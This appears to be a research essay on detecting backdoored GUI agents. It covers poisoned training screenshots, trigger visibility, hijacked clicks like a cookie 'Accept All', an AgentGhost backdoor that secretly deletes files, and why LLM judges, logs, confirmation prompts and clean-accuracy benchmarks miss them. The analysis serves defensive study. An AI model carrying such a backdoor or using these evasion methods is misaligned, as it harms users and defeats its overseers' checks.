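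The harness is easy to see, so in the adapted test 40 people tried to tell ten poisoned photographs, with an added harness, from ten genuine ones of dogs that really wore one. The photographs were mixed together. The participants were wrong about 58.5% of the poisoned pictures and 44.0% of the genuine ones, or 51.3% overall. They were slightly less likely to call an added harness fake (41.5%) than a real one (44.0%), which gives a d′ of about −0.06, too small to distinguish from 0 with this number of answers.

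The participants could not tell an added harness from a real one. But the test doesn't measure whether anyone would suspect that a harness controls the model. That would be hard to suspect, because nothing in the photograph links the harness to the wrong answer.

On a phone, an attacker doesn't even need to edit the screenshot. In the attack by Luo and colleagues, the trigger is a notification icon, which the operating system draws like any other. Because the screenshot is genuine, people looking for signs of tampering would score at chance. Human inspection can help only against marks that should not be on the screen.

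*SlowBA* asks whether a pop-up looks normal, which suits visible triggers better than asking whether people can see them. The test would need harmless pop-ups for comparison, because people call many of those abnormal too.

### Checking the labels instead of the pictures

Reviewing VisualTrap's training data is a much easier way to catch the attack than watching the screen, because the reviewer doesn't have to see the patch. A simple program can draw each labelled point on its screenshot. In a poisoned example, the reviewer would then see that the point for an element such as the search box is in the wrong place, perhaps on an empty part of the page.

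The wrong label also gives the trigger's location, because the recorded coordinates are those of the patch. A reviewer who zooms in on the labelled point will be looking at the square of noise.

The reviewer doesn't have to check every example either. If a share p of the examples is poisoned, a random sample of n examples includes at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

VisualTrap poisons 10% of the training examples by default, so a random sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one poisoned example. Ye and colleagues found that when the poisoning affected the vision part of the model, the attack still succeeded almost 90% of the time with only 5% of examples poisoned. At that rate, a reviewer would need to check 59 examples for a 95% chance of including a poisoned one, which would take about 20 minutes at 20 seconds per example.

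| Share of examples poisoned | Sample needed if the reviewer spots every wrong label | Sample needed if the reviewer misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

These sample sizes give a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned example, but they depend on which examples the reviewer draws from. VisualTrap's poisoned examples are 10% of the grounding data but only 6.5% of the whole training set, so a sample of 30 from the whole set would have an 87% chance of including one.

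Large datasets contain honest mistakes, so a reviewer who finds one wrong label may delete it without suspecting an attack. Several wrong labels that all point to the same kind of noisy square would be much harder to dismiss. If 10% of the examples are poisoned, a random sample of 61 has a 95% chance of including at least three poisoned ones.

An attacker could make this check take more work by poisoning a smaller share of the data, though Ye and colleagues found that the attack worked better with more poisoned data. In the run by Boisvert and colleagues in which a teacher agent obeyed planted instructions, 2.3% of the recordings were poisoned. A reviewer would need to check 129 random recordings for a 95% chance of including a poisoned one. Each recording covers a whole task, so it would also take longer to check than a single labelled point.

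### Poisoned data with correct labels

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Poison Once, Control Anywhere*, designed an attack that a label check would not find. They changed only the screenshots in the training data and left every instruction and recorded action as it was. No colour value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

The trigger isn't in the training data either. To plant the backdoor without it, Wang, Liang and colleagues adjusted the pixels of training screenshots so that training on them would push the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on a triggered screenshot with the attacker's answer. When the agent is in use, the attacker activates the backdoor by putting one of three marks on the screen: a small bar, a moving ball or a faint picture of a popular character.

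By default, the attack poisons 20% of the examples. With the ball as the trigger, the agent then performed the attacker's action 87.4% of the time. Poisoning only 10% lowered the rate to 80.5%, and halving the limit on the pixel changes instead lowered it to 75.3%. Unlike VisualTrap, this attack requires a copy of the model that the victim will train.

If 20% of the examples are poisoned, a random sample of 14 has a 95% chance of including a poisoned one. But it is hard to recognise, because the description matches the screenshot, the action is right, and the only thing wrong is faint noise.

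That noise could still be detectable. Software usually fills a page's background with one exact colour, so every pixel in a white area should have the value 255. After the attack, those values could vary between 247 and 255. A reviewer might see this as slight grain, especially after turning up the contrast, and a program could check for it automatically. But JPEG compression also disturbs flat colours, so the check would work best on lossless screenshots. If the reviewer could open the same app, they could expose the change more reliably by taking a fresh screenshot and subtracting one image from the other.

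Wang, Liang and colleagues call the changes imperceptible but report no test with people. Their image-similarity scores compare clean screenshots with triggered ones, so the scores cover the mark a user would see but not the noise a data reviewer would have to find.

The training data a reviewer checks contains the noise but not the trigger. The trigger appears on the user's screen, without the noise, and the user might well see it. The bar covers about 2% of the screen, and the picture of the character is blended in at 20% strength. A user who noticed either would still have to realise that it was more than decoration.

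Someone who downloads only the weights can't do either kind of data review. Kou and colleagues observe that organisations increasingly deploy agents this way. A developer who fine-tunes such a model can check their own recordings, but those may be clean if the poisoning happened earlier. Even if the publisher releases a dataset with the model, the downloader can't easily confirm that the publisher trained on that version.

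### How to test people on agent screenshots

An adequate test would use real screenshots from phones, websites and desktop programs, shown at their normal size, with a trigger in half of them. No participant would see both versions of the same screen, because users don't have a clean version to compare against. Researchers should test the same patch sizes and noise levels that they use to measure the attack success rate. Otherwise, they could report the success rate of a strong trigger after showing people only a weaker one.

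The clean screens also need oddities, such as compression marks, badges and strange adverts, or participants could do well by flagging anything unusual. For triggers that look like ordinary objects, the clean screens should contain genuine examples of the same object, as in Wang, Chen and colleagues' test. Some of the triggered screens should have an obvious trigger, to check that participants are paying attention.

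One group could get a full briefing and unlimited time, to show what people can see under the best conditions. Another could get the same briefing but only three seconds per screen. A third would supervise an agent through an ordinary task with no warning, and the researchers would ask only afterwards whether anything on the screen had looked odd. Comparing the groups would show how much people miss because the trigger is hard to see and how much because they aren't looking for it.

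Researchers should report the hit rate and the false alarm rate separately, with d′ for each participant in the groups that judge many screens. To claim that a trigger is invisible, they also need enough answers to rule out a modest ability to see it. Near chance level, about 300 independent answers on triggered screens and 300 on clean ones would give d′ a margin of error of about 0.2. One person's answers aren't fully independent, so the study should collect answers from many people.

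Data reviewers need a separate test. They would check a sample of training examples with the labelled points drawn on the screenshots. The sample would include honest labelling mistakes and poisoned examples, some with wrong labels and others with correct labels and faint noise. The researchers would record how many of each kind the reviewers found, how long they took, and whether they recognised an attack or just corrected the labels.

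## Would a person watching the agent notice the wrong action?

A user who misses the trigger can still notice the wrong click, because it happens on the screen they are watching. To object to it, they need some idea of what the agent should have done instead, but they don't need to know anything about backdoors.

### The cookie button

In an example from Ye and colleagues, a VisualTrap agent has to search for a MacBook on an eBay page that also shows a cookie banner. On the clean screen, the agent ignores the banner and continues searching. When the patch is on the banner's "Accept All" button, the agent clicks the button instead, agreeing to let the site store cookies. Ye and colleagues warn that this could harm the user's privacy.

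Someone watching would see a banner disappear after a click, and many people close banners this way several times a day. The agent can then return to the search and produce the list of laptops the user asked for, so a user who checks only the result would find the task done. Cheng and colleagues include this recovery in their definition of a backdoored phone agent, which continues with the next step after the malicious action.

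*When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), a study of how agents stray from their users' intentions, counts an action as misaligned if nobody could justify it as part of a legitimate way to reach the user's goal. The cookie click is a borderline case. It makes sense to dismiss a banner that can get in the way of a search, and clicking "Accept All" does that. The user could object only to the choice of button, and many users have no firm view about that.

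If the attacker's action is one that normal agents often take, seeing it gives a user little reason to suspect a backdoor. Suppose normal agents click "Accept All" on 40% of cookie banners but open the alarm clock on only one in 10,000 screens during a shopping task, and a backdoored agent performs the attacker's action on 95% of screens with the trigger. If that action is opening the alarm clock, seeing it multiplies the odds that a trigger is present by 0.95/0.0001, or 9,500. If it is clicking "Accept All", seeing it multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.4, or about 2.4. A user who initially put the chance of a trigger at one in a million would raise it to about 1% after seeing the alarm clock opened, but only to 2.4 in a million after seeing the cookie click.

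The cookie button is only an illustration. Ye and colleagues don't report how many of the clicks on randomly marked elements in their measured tests would have looked reasonable. Many probably looked odd, such as a click on a footer link in the middle of a search. A real attacker would place the patch more carefully, but a seller who can only upload a product picture can only attract clicks to that product. Those clicks may go unnoticed on a shopping site, where users expect the agent to click on products.

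### Actions chosen to suit the screen

*AdapAction*, a paper from the computer-vision conference CVPR 2026, describes a backdoor designed to make the agent's harmful action look plausible. The agent picks an action that suits both the current screen and the user's request, whereas many earlier backdoors perform one fixed action regardless of what is on the screen. The attack success rate reached 100% on two sets of recorded phone tasks.

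In *AdapAction*, a language model judged whether each action followed the instruction, made sense on the screen and was safe. It caught nearly all of the fixed-action attacks, but the adaptive ones consistently evaded it. According to a summary of the paper on the website Paper Notes, the judge flagged 38% of the adaptive attacks for failing at least one of these checks, but it also flagged 28% of clean cases. These two figures come only from that summary, though the paper's abstract supports the general pattern.

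If the figures are right, the judge could barely tell the adaptive attacks from normal use. It flagged 38% of the attacks and 28% of the clean cases. An alarm was only about 1.4 times as likely in an attack as in a clean case, so an alarm would be weak evidence that anything was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.3, compared with 1.2 for the people who looked for bent traffic signs. The judge caught at least 94% of the fixed-action attacks, according to the same summary, which gives a d′ above 2.

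None of this measures what a user would notice, and it isn't obvious whether a user would do better or worse than the judge. The user gave the instruction and knows things that the judge has to infer, such as how much they want to spend. But the judge applies explicit rules to every action, while a user may see the action for a few seconds and be thinking about something else.

### What people notice while they watch

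*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar situation. Each of the 22 participants did eight web tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others. Each task had its own website, built for the study, with one dark pattern in it. A dark pattern is a design that manipulates users, such as a consent box ticked in advance. Participants were not told that the study was about dark patterns. They watched recordings of Operator's runs, which they could pause, allow to continue if they approved, or skip if they disagreed.

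Averaged over the 16 tasks, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% of the time when overseeing the agent. The results show an improvement with oversight in ten tasks, no difference in four and a decline in two, although Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14. Each task had only about 11 people in each condition.

Much of the overseers' success was probably due to Operator itself. When Tang and colleagues ran it without an overseer, it avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. The overseers did almost perfectly on those 11 tasks and much worse on the other five.

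| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Consent box ticked in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded choice | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Demand for personal data | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Average of the other 11 tasks | 89.9% | 98.4% |

If the recordings matched those earlier runs, the overseers rarely had a wrong action to catch. On the five tasks where the decision came to them, they avoided the manipulation 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% alone, which is a real improvement but far from reliable.

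How people watched may be more informative than the rates. They tended to step in at the first thing they didn't expect, such as the agent skipping past the terms and conditions, and otherwise let it carry on. Someone watching this way would notice an agent that opened the alarm clock, but probably not one that accepted cookies.

Their attention also narrowed to whatever the agent had selected. One participant said of the products the agent passed over, "I did not even see other ones." Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions as a result. Some followed only the plan, which would be the worst way to watch an agent with a backdoor in its grounding model.

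Narrowed attention is less clearly an obstacle to noticing a backdoor. The participants mostly missed things elsewhere on the page, and a hijacked click lands where the user is already looking. But to see that "Accept All" was a poor choice, the user also has to notice the button next to it.

The manipulation in this study came from the websites, not from a backdoored model, and Tang and colleagues had chosen Operator because it was the most robust of the six agents they tried. Their participants also had a pause button and spent no money of their own. The results are some evidence of how people divide their attention, but they can't be used to estimate how often people would notice a hijacked click.

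Users may also fail to question a cookie click out of habit. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 39 people each do six web tasks on pages altered, for example, to collect private data or sell an unwanted subscription. All but one accepted a privacy policy containing malicious instructions, even though the researchers had told them to avoid privacy violations.

Before and after each task, the participants rated how willing they would be to give it to an agent. Their willingness did not change significantly for any of the six kinds of attack. The participants did the tasks themselves rather than watching an agent, so this result doesn't show whether people keep trusting agents after watching them go wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest that the participants may not have realised that anything was wrong. With only 39 people, the study could also have missed a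 change smaller than about half a standard deviation.

This study had no backdoored model either. Its limited relevance is that people routinely agree to things on websites without reading them, so an agent that does the same will look normal.

### Confidence in finished work

Many users won't watch the agent at all. They will give it a task, do something else and then look at the result. The best evidence on how well people catch errors this way comes from programming. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people a coding agent and six short Python tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied checks fail in two others, and had a silent defect that the checks missed in the remaining two.

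In one silent defect, code meant to total a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did more than the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but only 35 cases produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. In five of those 35, the person misread the evidence.

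A user who sees a list of laptops is in a similar position to a programmer who sees the checks pass. Both see a real result, but it is unrelated to the step that went wrong. The user's confidence that the agent behaved correctly is therefore weak evidence that it did.

Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at how often people fixed silent defects after an obvious failure. People fixed 12 of 24 defects that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 that came after an intervening task with correct code. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, it would make backdoors harder to catch, because a backdoored agent may work correctly on hundreds of screens between triggers.

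The 39% figure doesn't carry over to watching an agent, because the researchers had planted honest-looking mistakes in code, with no backdoored model and no clicking. Spotting the mistakes also took programming skill. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of them and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Most people can understand a click on a cookie button without training, which should make a wrong click easier to catch. But code stays on the screen and the programmer can run it again, while an agent can move on from a click in three seconds. People spent longer on the tasks where they recognised the defect (10.8 minutes on average) than on those where they missed it (5.8 minutes).

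### What a log shows afterwards

A reviewer has more time to check each step in a log than when watching the agent live. A good log records the screenshot, the action, its coordinates and any reason the model wrote down for each step. The reviewer can plot each click on its screenshot, as a data reviewer can plot the labelled points in a training set. In a modular agent with a poisoned grounding model, the log might read "click the search box" while the plotted click is on "Accept All". No normal plan explains that mismatch, but an ordinary grounding error could, so the reviewer would want to see it happen more than once.

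Checking the log only works if it includes screenshots, because coordinates alone don't show what was under the click. An end-to-end model may also write its own reasons, and a backdoor could in principle alter those along with the click. The log might then give "dismiss the cookie banner" as the reason for the wrong click, and a reviewer would see no conflict between them.

The website's own records are far less useful. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Microsoft in which Operator clicked a harmless-looking button that concealed another control. The click triggered a simulated payment in the user's logged-in session. Operator did not ask for confirmation, and its click was indistinguishable from a real user's in the downstream logs. OpenAI has since added mitigations.

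That test used clickjacking and needed no backdoor. Operator clicked the button that matched the user's request, but the page was deceptive. eBay's records would show only that the account holder had accepted cookies, and a backdoor would create the same problem of attribution. But the agent's own log should be more revealing for a backdoor, because a hijacked click lands on an element that the task didn't call for, while the screenshot in the clickjacking test would show a sensible click on the right button.

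A reviewer still has to look at the right log entry. Random sampling is much less useful here than for training data, because a backdoor might fire only once in thousands of steps. A reviewer who samples 5% of the log would have a 5% chance of including that step. It makes more sense to pull out every step where the agent gave consent, spent money or shared data. That would find the cookie click caused by the backdoor, but also all the cookie clicks the agent made for ordinary reasons.

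Ye and colleagues suggest auditing actions for patterns such as repeated clicks in unexpected places. They also warn that a trigger's effect may unfold over several steps of a task, so catching it in real time takes a lot of resources. Someone reviewing the actions later can see the whole sequence, but by then the agent has already acted.

### Would confirmation prompts be enough?

Perhaps nobody needs to watch the agent or read its logs, as long as it has to ask before doing anything serious. Some evidence supports this. Tang and colleagues observed that participants almost always examined the agent's action when a prompt explicitly asked them to, for example before the agent placed an order. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, Operator, which stops or asks when it encounters sensitive information, obeyed the malicious instructions in privacy policies 18% of the time, compared with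 41% to 74% for the five other agents.

Because of this caution, Operator completed only 26% to 51% of the tasks, depending on the attack, while every other agent completed at least 69%. It would presumably complete more if a user answered its questions. A prompt also protects the user only when something recognises that the action needs one, and Operator did not always catch such actions. On pages with a paid membership switched on in advance, it left the membership on 74% of the time.

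In current agents, the model itself often determines when to request the user's confirmation. Jones and colleagues describe these requests as depending on the model's judgement of what is sensitive, with no fixed rule to enforce them. This is a weak safeguard if the model may have a backdoor. An attacker who can train a model to click a button can probably also train it not to request confirmation first, though none of these studies tested that. In a modular agent, the attacker wouldn't need to. The planning model's next step is a harmless click on the search box, so it has no reason to request confirmation, even if the click lands elsewhere.

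Even when a prompt appears, the agent may do something other than what the user approved, and Jones and colleagues point out that the system has no way to check that the two match. They also expect people who see too many prompts to get used to agreeing, which is plausible, but they did not measure it. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude from their programming study that a final approval step does not make oversight meaningful if the person doesn't understand the work well enough to judge it.

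A better prompt would come from software outside the model. Jones and colleagues recommend fixed rules at the system level, and a fresh login for payments and account changes. The prompt could also show an enlarged picture of the spot the agent is about to click, instead of the model's description. A user who expected a search box and saw "Accept All" would have a fair chance of noticing, and the enlargement might even make the patch visible. This could work well for payments, messages and deletions, which are rare enough for people to read each prompt. But few users would put up with a prompt for every click, and most systems would let a small action like accepting cookies through without one.

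## Why does a clean-accuracy audit miss the backdoor?

Running a benchmark before deploying an agent doesn't depend on anyone's eyesight or attention. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes such a check, in which the user measures the model's accuracy on data the supplier has never seen and accepts the model if the accuracy reaches a target.

They then built models that pass the check. Their classifier for American traffic signs lost less than 1% of its accuracy on normal pictures, but it read a stop sign with a certain sticker on it as a speed limit sign. Keeping the test pictures secret gave no protection, because the backdoor stayed hidden as long as none of them showed the sticker.

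### The trigger has no weight in the score

The total error on a test is a weighted sum of the errors on two kinds of screen:

E = (1 − w) × E_clean + w × E_trig

An agent's overall error rate on a test is (1 − w) × E_clean + w × E_trig, where w is the share of test screens that contain the trigger, E_clean is the error rate on screens without it, and E_trig is the error rate on screens with it. In a clean-accuracy audit w is 0, so E_trig has no effect on the result. An agent that gets every clean screen right could score 100% even if it follows the trigger every time it appears.

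A small share of screens in real use may contain the trigger, but this barely changes the agent's total error rate. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 21% of clean screens and 95% of triggered ones. If one screen in 1,000 contains the trigger, the agent's total error rate is 21.07%, so a benchmark drawn at random from real use would give almost the same score as a clean one. If one screen in ten contained the trigger, the error rate would be 28.4%, which an auditor would probably notice.

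Testing on more clean screens only makes the estimate of E_clean more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an unlimited set of similar questions, so the error bars describe how well the score estimates the average over that set. If the set contains no triggers, narrower error bars don't measure how the agent behaves on triggered screens.

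A developer who adapts a downloaded model and tests it again can still miss the backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored classifier to recognise Swedish traffic signs. The new classifier performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was in the picture, but a test on Swedish signs without the trigger would not have shown this.

### What a thousand clean screens can prove

An auditor could ignore ordinary mistakes and look only for a harmful action, such as a payment nobody asked for. Suppose the agent makes no such payment on 1,000 benchmark screens. If the true rate of these payments is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. With n = 1,000, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%.

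Medical researchers apply the same rule. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no cases does not prove a treatment harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied and for how long. If a drug is dangerous only when combined with alcohol, a trial of 1,000 non-drinkers cannot show how high the risk to drinkers is.

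The 0.3% limit also applies only to screens like those in the test. According to *Iris* (2024), experienced annotators captured the ScreenSpot screenshots during their daily use of phones and computers. Those screenshots won't contain a noise patch that an attacker invents later.

The auditor can still use the 1,000 clean screens to put an upper bound on the false activation rate, if they know which action to look for. But those screens can't replace even one screen with the trigger, which would have a 95% chance of setting off the backdoor if the attack success rate is 95%.

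### Could a small loss of accuracy give the backdoor away?

A clean-accuracy audit might still reveal a backdoor if planting it lowers the model's accuracy on clean screens and the benchmark is precise enough to detect the loss. In VisualTrap's fully poisoned 7B model, accuracy on ScreenSpot fell 0.3 percentage points, from 79.0% to 78.7%.

The standard error of a benchmark score is the typical distance between the score and the model's true accuracy. For an accuracy p on n independent items, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 1.2 points for an accuracy of 0.79 on 1,200 items, roughly the size of ScreenSpot. If two equally good models are each tested on their own random set of 1,200 items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 times as large, or about 1.7 points. Their scores can then easily differ by 1.96 × 1.7, or about 3.3 points, from sampling alone. The accuracy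 loss in VisualTrap was less than a tenth of that.

Miller gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a true difference δ. With the usual settings, which are a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), it comes to

n = 7.85 × V / δ²,

where V is the variance of the difference on one item. For two models tested on separate items, V is 0.79 × 0.21 + 0.787 × 0.213, or about 0.334. With δ = 0.003, each model needs roughly 290,000 items. ScreenSpot has 1,272. ScreenSpot-Pro, a harder benchmark built from professional software, has 1,581, as *GUI-Actor* (2025) reports.

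The auditor needs far fewer items if both models are tested on the same ones. Many items are easy for both models or hard for both, and these cancel out in an item-by-item comparison, so only the items that exactly one model gets right add noise. The last column below assumes that these make up 10% of items, slightly less than a third of the share expected if the two models' mistakes were unrelated.

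| True loss, from 79% | Items per model, separate tests | Items, both models on the same test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,100 | 310 |
| 3 points | 3,000 | 860 |
| 1 point | 26,500 | 7,800 |
| 0.3 points | 291,000 | 87,000 |

On these assumptions, ScreenSpot is large enough to detect a loss of about 2.5 points if both models are run on the same test. Ye and colleagues used the same benchmark for both models, so 3.3 points overstates the noise in their comparison. With 10% disagreement, the margin would be about 1.8 points, which is still six times the loss they measured.

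If a model's answers vary randomly between attempts, an auditor can also ask each question several times and average the results. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two language models are compared on the same test, this variation usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does. Averaging would therefore help, although it can't remove the noise from the choice of questions.

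Even a perfect measurement of a 0.3-point loss in clean accuracy would not reveal its cause. Two training runs without a backdoor rarely produce equally accurate models. When Cheng and colleagues varied a single training setting in their backdoored agent, the share of clean steps it got exactly right ranged from 74.4% to 78.9%. The clean reference model scored 75.8%, within that range.

### Related steps and whole tasks

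The calculations so far treat benchmark items as independent, but they often aren't. ScreenSpot's 1,272 instructions share 610 screenshots, so a model that misreads one screenshot may get two items wrong for the same reason.

The problem is probably worse when the items are steps of a task, because an agent that misunderstands a request is likely to get several steps wrong. Cheng and colleagues used the AndroidControl test set, which has 8,444 steps from only 1,543 phone tasks. If all the steps in a task succeeded or failed together, the 8,444 steps would give no more information than 1,543 independent ones, and the margin of error would be about 2.3 times larger.

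Miller recommends correcting for this with clustered standard errors. The correction takes every pair of items in the same group, multiplies their deviations from the average score, and adds the products to the variance. If items in a group tend to go right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. For a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

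Auditors can also score whole tasks, which magnifies small differences between agents. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, never recovers from a mistake, and makes its mistakes independently, it will complete 0.95¹⁵, or 46.3%, of its 15-step tasks. At 94% per step it will complete 39.5%, so a one-point drop in step accuracy lowers the task completion rate by almost seven points.

Scoring whole tasks makes the loss larger and easier to notice, but no easier to confirm, because each task gives only one result where its steps would have given 15. Detecting the fall from 46% to 40% with 80% power takes about 830 tasks per model, or 12,400 steps. Scoring each step separately would take about 8,200 steps.

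With weak agents, whole-task scores can hide the loss. On one of the Mind2Web test sets, Ye and colleagues' reference agent got 35.0% of steps right and the fully poisoned one got 33.5%. In 1,000 five-step tasks, agents with those rates would complete about five and four, respectively, so a developer would see both fail nearly every time.

### The missing clean model

All these comparisons need a clean reference model, and someone who downloads a checkpoint usually doesn't have one. To make one, they would need the publisher's training data without the poisoned examples and enough computing power to train on it.

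Gu and colleagues suggest that the user's target accuracy might come from knowledge of the task, a simpler model the user has trained, or an agreement with the supplier. None of these shows what the same model would have scored without poisoning. If the user's own simple model scores 75%, and an honest version of the downloaded model would have scored 79%, poisoning can lower the model's accuracy by four points and the model will still pass.

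Clean models also vary widely in accuracy. On the version of AndroidControl that gives the agent an instruction for each step, Cheng and colleagues' three clean models got between 68.7% and 79.9% of steps exactly right. The smallest, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, scored highest, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL scored lowest. An auditor therefore can't tell from a score of 70% whether a model is clean or backdoored.

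The score on the checkpoint's own web page is the obvious substitute for a reference model, but the attacker may have supplied it. InfoQ (2026) reports that Hugging Face lets publishers submit benchmark results for their own models. Other users can also propose results, but the publisher can close their proposals or hide the results.

Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a "verified" badge for scores from evaluations that ran on the company's own job service. The badge makes it harder to invent a score, but an attacker with a well-made backdoor can publish the backdoored model's true score on a trigger-free benchmark. A downloader who repeats the test will get about the same number and may take the match as a sign that the model is safe.

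A mismatch between scores can have an innocent cause. ScreenSpot-v2 corrects wrong annotations and ambiguous instructions in the original ScreenSpot but has the same number of items. A downloader who compares a score on one version with a score on the other might find a difference caused by the benchmark rather than the model.

### Why published backdoors usually pass

Attack studies usually report that clean accuracy barely changed. This is weak evidence that backdoors rarely damage a model's ordinary work, because normal accuracy is partly a condition for calling the attack a success. Ye and colleagues list normal behaviour on clean inputs among their constraints. *SlowBA*'s mathematical definition of the attack requires the backdoored model's accuracy on clean inputs to be approximately equal to the original model's. Researchers whose backdoor fails this condition have a reason to change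 the training and try again, so the failures are less likely to be reported as a main result.

Cheng and colleagues did publish some failures. Before designing their own attack, AgentGhost, they planted two older text backdoors, AddSent and SynAttack, in OS-Atlas. A fixed sentence in the user's request triggers AddSent, and a particular sentence structure triggers SynAttack. The table gives results on AndroidControl, where the agent gets an instruction for each step.

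| Model | Clean steps with the right type of action | Clean steps exactly right | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reference | 97.0% | 75.8% | not applicable |
| AddSent | 74.6% | 61.1% | 99.8% |
| SynAttack | 72.5% | 59.8% | 70.1% |
| AgentGhost | 96.1% | 76.4% | 100.0% |

The two older attacks lowered the share of steps the agent got exactly right by 15 to 16 points, a drop that any developer with a clean reference model would have noticed. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop to a conflict in training between the attack and the agent's normal task.

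AgentGhost avoids most of this damage. Its backdoor activates only when two conditions hold at once, one in the user's request and one in the progress of the task. For example, if the user asks for a new app and the agent has already scrolled, the agent deletes the contents of a folder in the background, then carries on with the task. Most of these conditions are not visual marks, although one can be a pop-up on the screen. The training also makes the model's internal representations of triggered and clean steps more distinct.

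Cheng and colleagues report that the backdoor lowers normal performance by only 1%. That fits the table and their results on a second benchmark, but not the harder version of AndroidControl, in which the agent receives only the overall goal. There, the share of steps with the right type of action fell 3.1 points, from 86.0% to 82.9%. If the test used all 8,444 steps, sampling noise is unlikely to explain the drop, even if the steps within each task were completely dependent.

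The loss was also uneven across actions. On steps that required scrolling, the backdoored agent chose the right type of action 70.8% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the clean model. Someone with the clean model could have found this drop by breaking the score down by action, but they would not have known that a backdoor caused it, because scrolling seems to be fragile. In another of Cheng and colleagues' tests, adding examples to the prompt without changing the weights lowered the same figure to 78.2%.

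*SlowBA* reports a worse failure in a comparison test that adapted VisualTrap's noise patch to make the agent's answers longer. The answers stayed the same length, and accuracy on clean web pages fell from 67.5% to 28.6%. Ye and colleagues did not design VisualTrap for this purpose, but the result shows that a backdoor can miss its goal and also damage clean accuracy when the training doesn't suit that goal.

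Researchers train several versions of a backdoored agent, run the benchmark on each, and release one that scores normally. Published results therefore can't show what share of all backdoors an audit would catch. An audit might well catch a clumsy attacker's backdoor, but a careful attacker can select a version the same way researchers do.

### Harm outside the score

An accuracy score can also miss a backdoor that leaves the agent's answers correct. In *SlowBA*, published at the computer-vision conference ECCV 2026, a pop-up slows the agent by making it write a long and mostly pointless chain of reasoning before it acts. On web pages, the pop-up looks like the site's request to show notifications. The agent's average response there grew from 158 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) to 722.

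The researchers first trained GUI-R1, an open agent model with 3 billion parameters, on long-winded answers that ended in the right action. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a numerical reward, to encourage long answers when the pop-up was present and discourage them when it was absent.

| Test screens | Original model, no pop-up | Backdoored model, no pop-up | Original model, pop-up | Backdoored model, pop-up | Extra response time with pop-up (backdoored model) |
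|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 67.5% | 63.1% | 60.5% | 49.3% | 67% |
| Desktop | 34.4% | 33.2% | 35.6% | 34.9% | 143% |
| Android | 43.6% | 38.4% | 41.1% | 36.2% | 191% |

On desktop screens, the backdoored model was slightly more accurate with the trigger pop-up than without it. Even a desktop test that showed the pop-up on every screen would have missed the backdoor if it recorded only whether each answer was right.

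In the other two rows, the backdoored model lost 4.4 points on clean web pages and 5.2 on clean Android screens, more than *SlowBA*'s description of accuracy as largely preserved suggests. An auditor with the original model could detect the loss on web pages by testing each model on a separate set of about 1,800 items, or on fewer if both were tested on the same items. But the auditor couldn't be sure that the backdoor caused the loss, because the original model had not gone through the extra training.

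The delay could matter when time is short. In the train-ticket example, the pop-up lengthened the purchase from 8.98 to 15.47 seconds, and the researchers point out that popular tickets can sell out in that time. The user would see the agent do everything correctly but too late. The pop-up itself wouldn't raise much suspicion either, since people in the rating test called it abnormal in only 5.8% of their answers.

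A benchmark could record response times as well as accuracy. It would reveal the slowdown only if the test included the pop-up, because the training discourages long answers on clean screens.

Scoring rules can hide wrong clicks too. When the recorded answer is a single point, the test in *SlowBA* accepts any click within 140 pixels of it. Cheng and colleagues accept clicks within 14% of the screen's width, or 151 pixels on a screenshot 1,080 pixels wide. If a cookie banner has "Reject" next to "Accept All", a hijacked click could land on the wrong button and still count as correct.

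Whole-task scores can also miss a backdoor. If an AgentGhost agent deletes files and then installs the requested app, a benchmark that checks only whether the app is installed would record a success.

### What the audit can still catch

A clean-accuracy audit is still worth running because it catches bad models and attacks that need no trigger. Gu and colleagues cite one such attack on models trained jointly by many users, in which poisoning 10% of the data caused errors on a chosen class 99% of the time. They expected an ordinary validation test to expose it. Anyone who knows roughly what the model should score would also notice a careless backdoor, such as the two text attacks on OS-Atlas.

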